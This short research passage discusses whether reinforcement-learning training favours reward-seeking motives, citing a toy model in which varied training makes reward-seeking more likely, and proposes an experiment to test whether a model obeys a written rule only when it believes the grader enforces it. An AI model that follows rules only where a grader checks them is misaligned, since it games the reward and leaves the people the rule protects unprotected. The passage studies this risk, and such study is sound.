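Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. However, *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that holds for real systems, designers face a trade-off, because they would also use varied training to teach a model to tell one rule from another.

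Researchers could test this with the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could teach one copy of a model that the grader counts newcomers and the developers do not, teach another copy the reverse, and offer both copies HELP and ADD in a simulated community. If the copies chose differently, the written rule would protect the residents only while the model believed that the grader enforced it.
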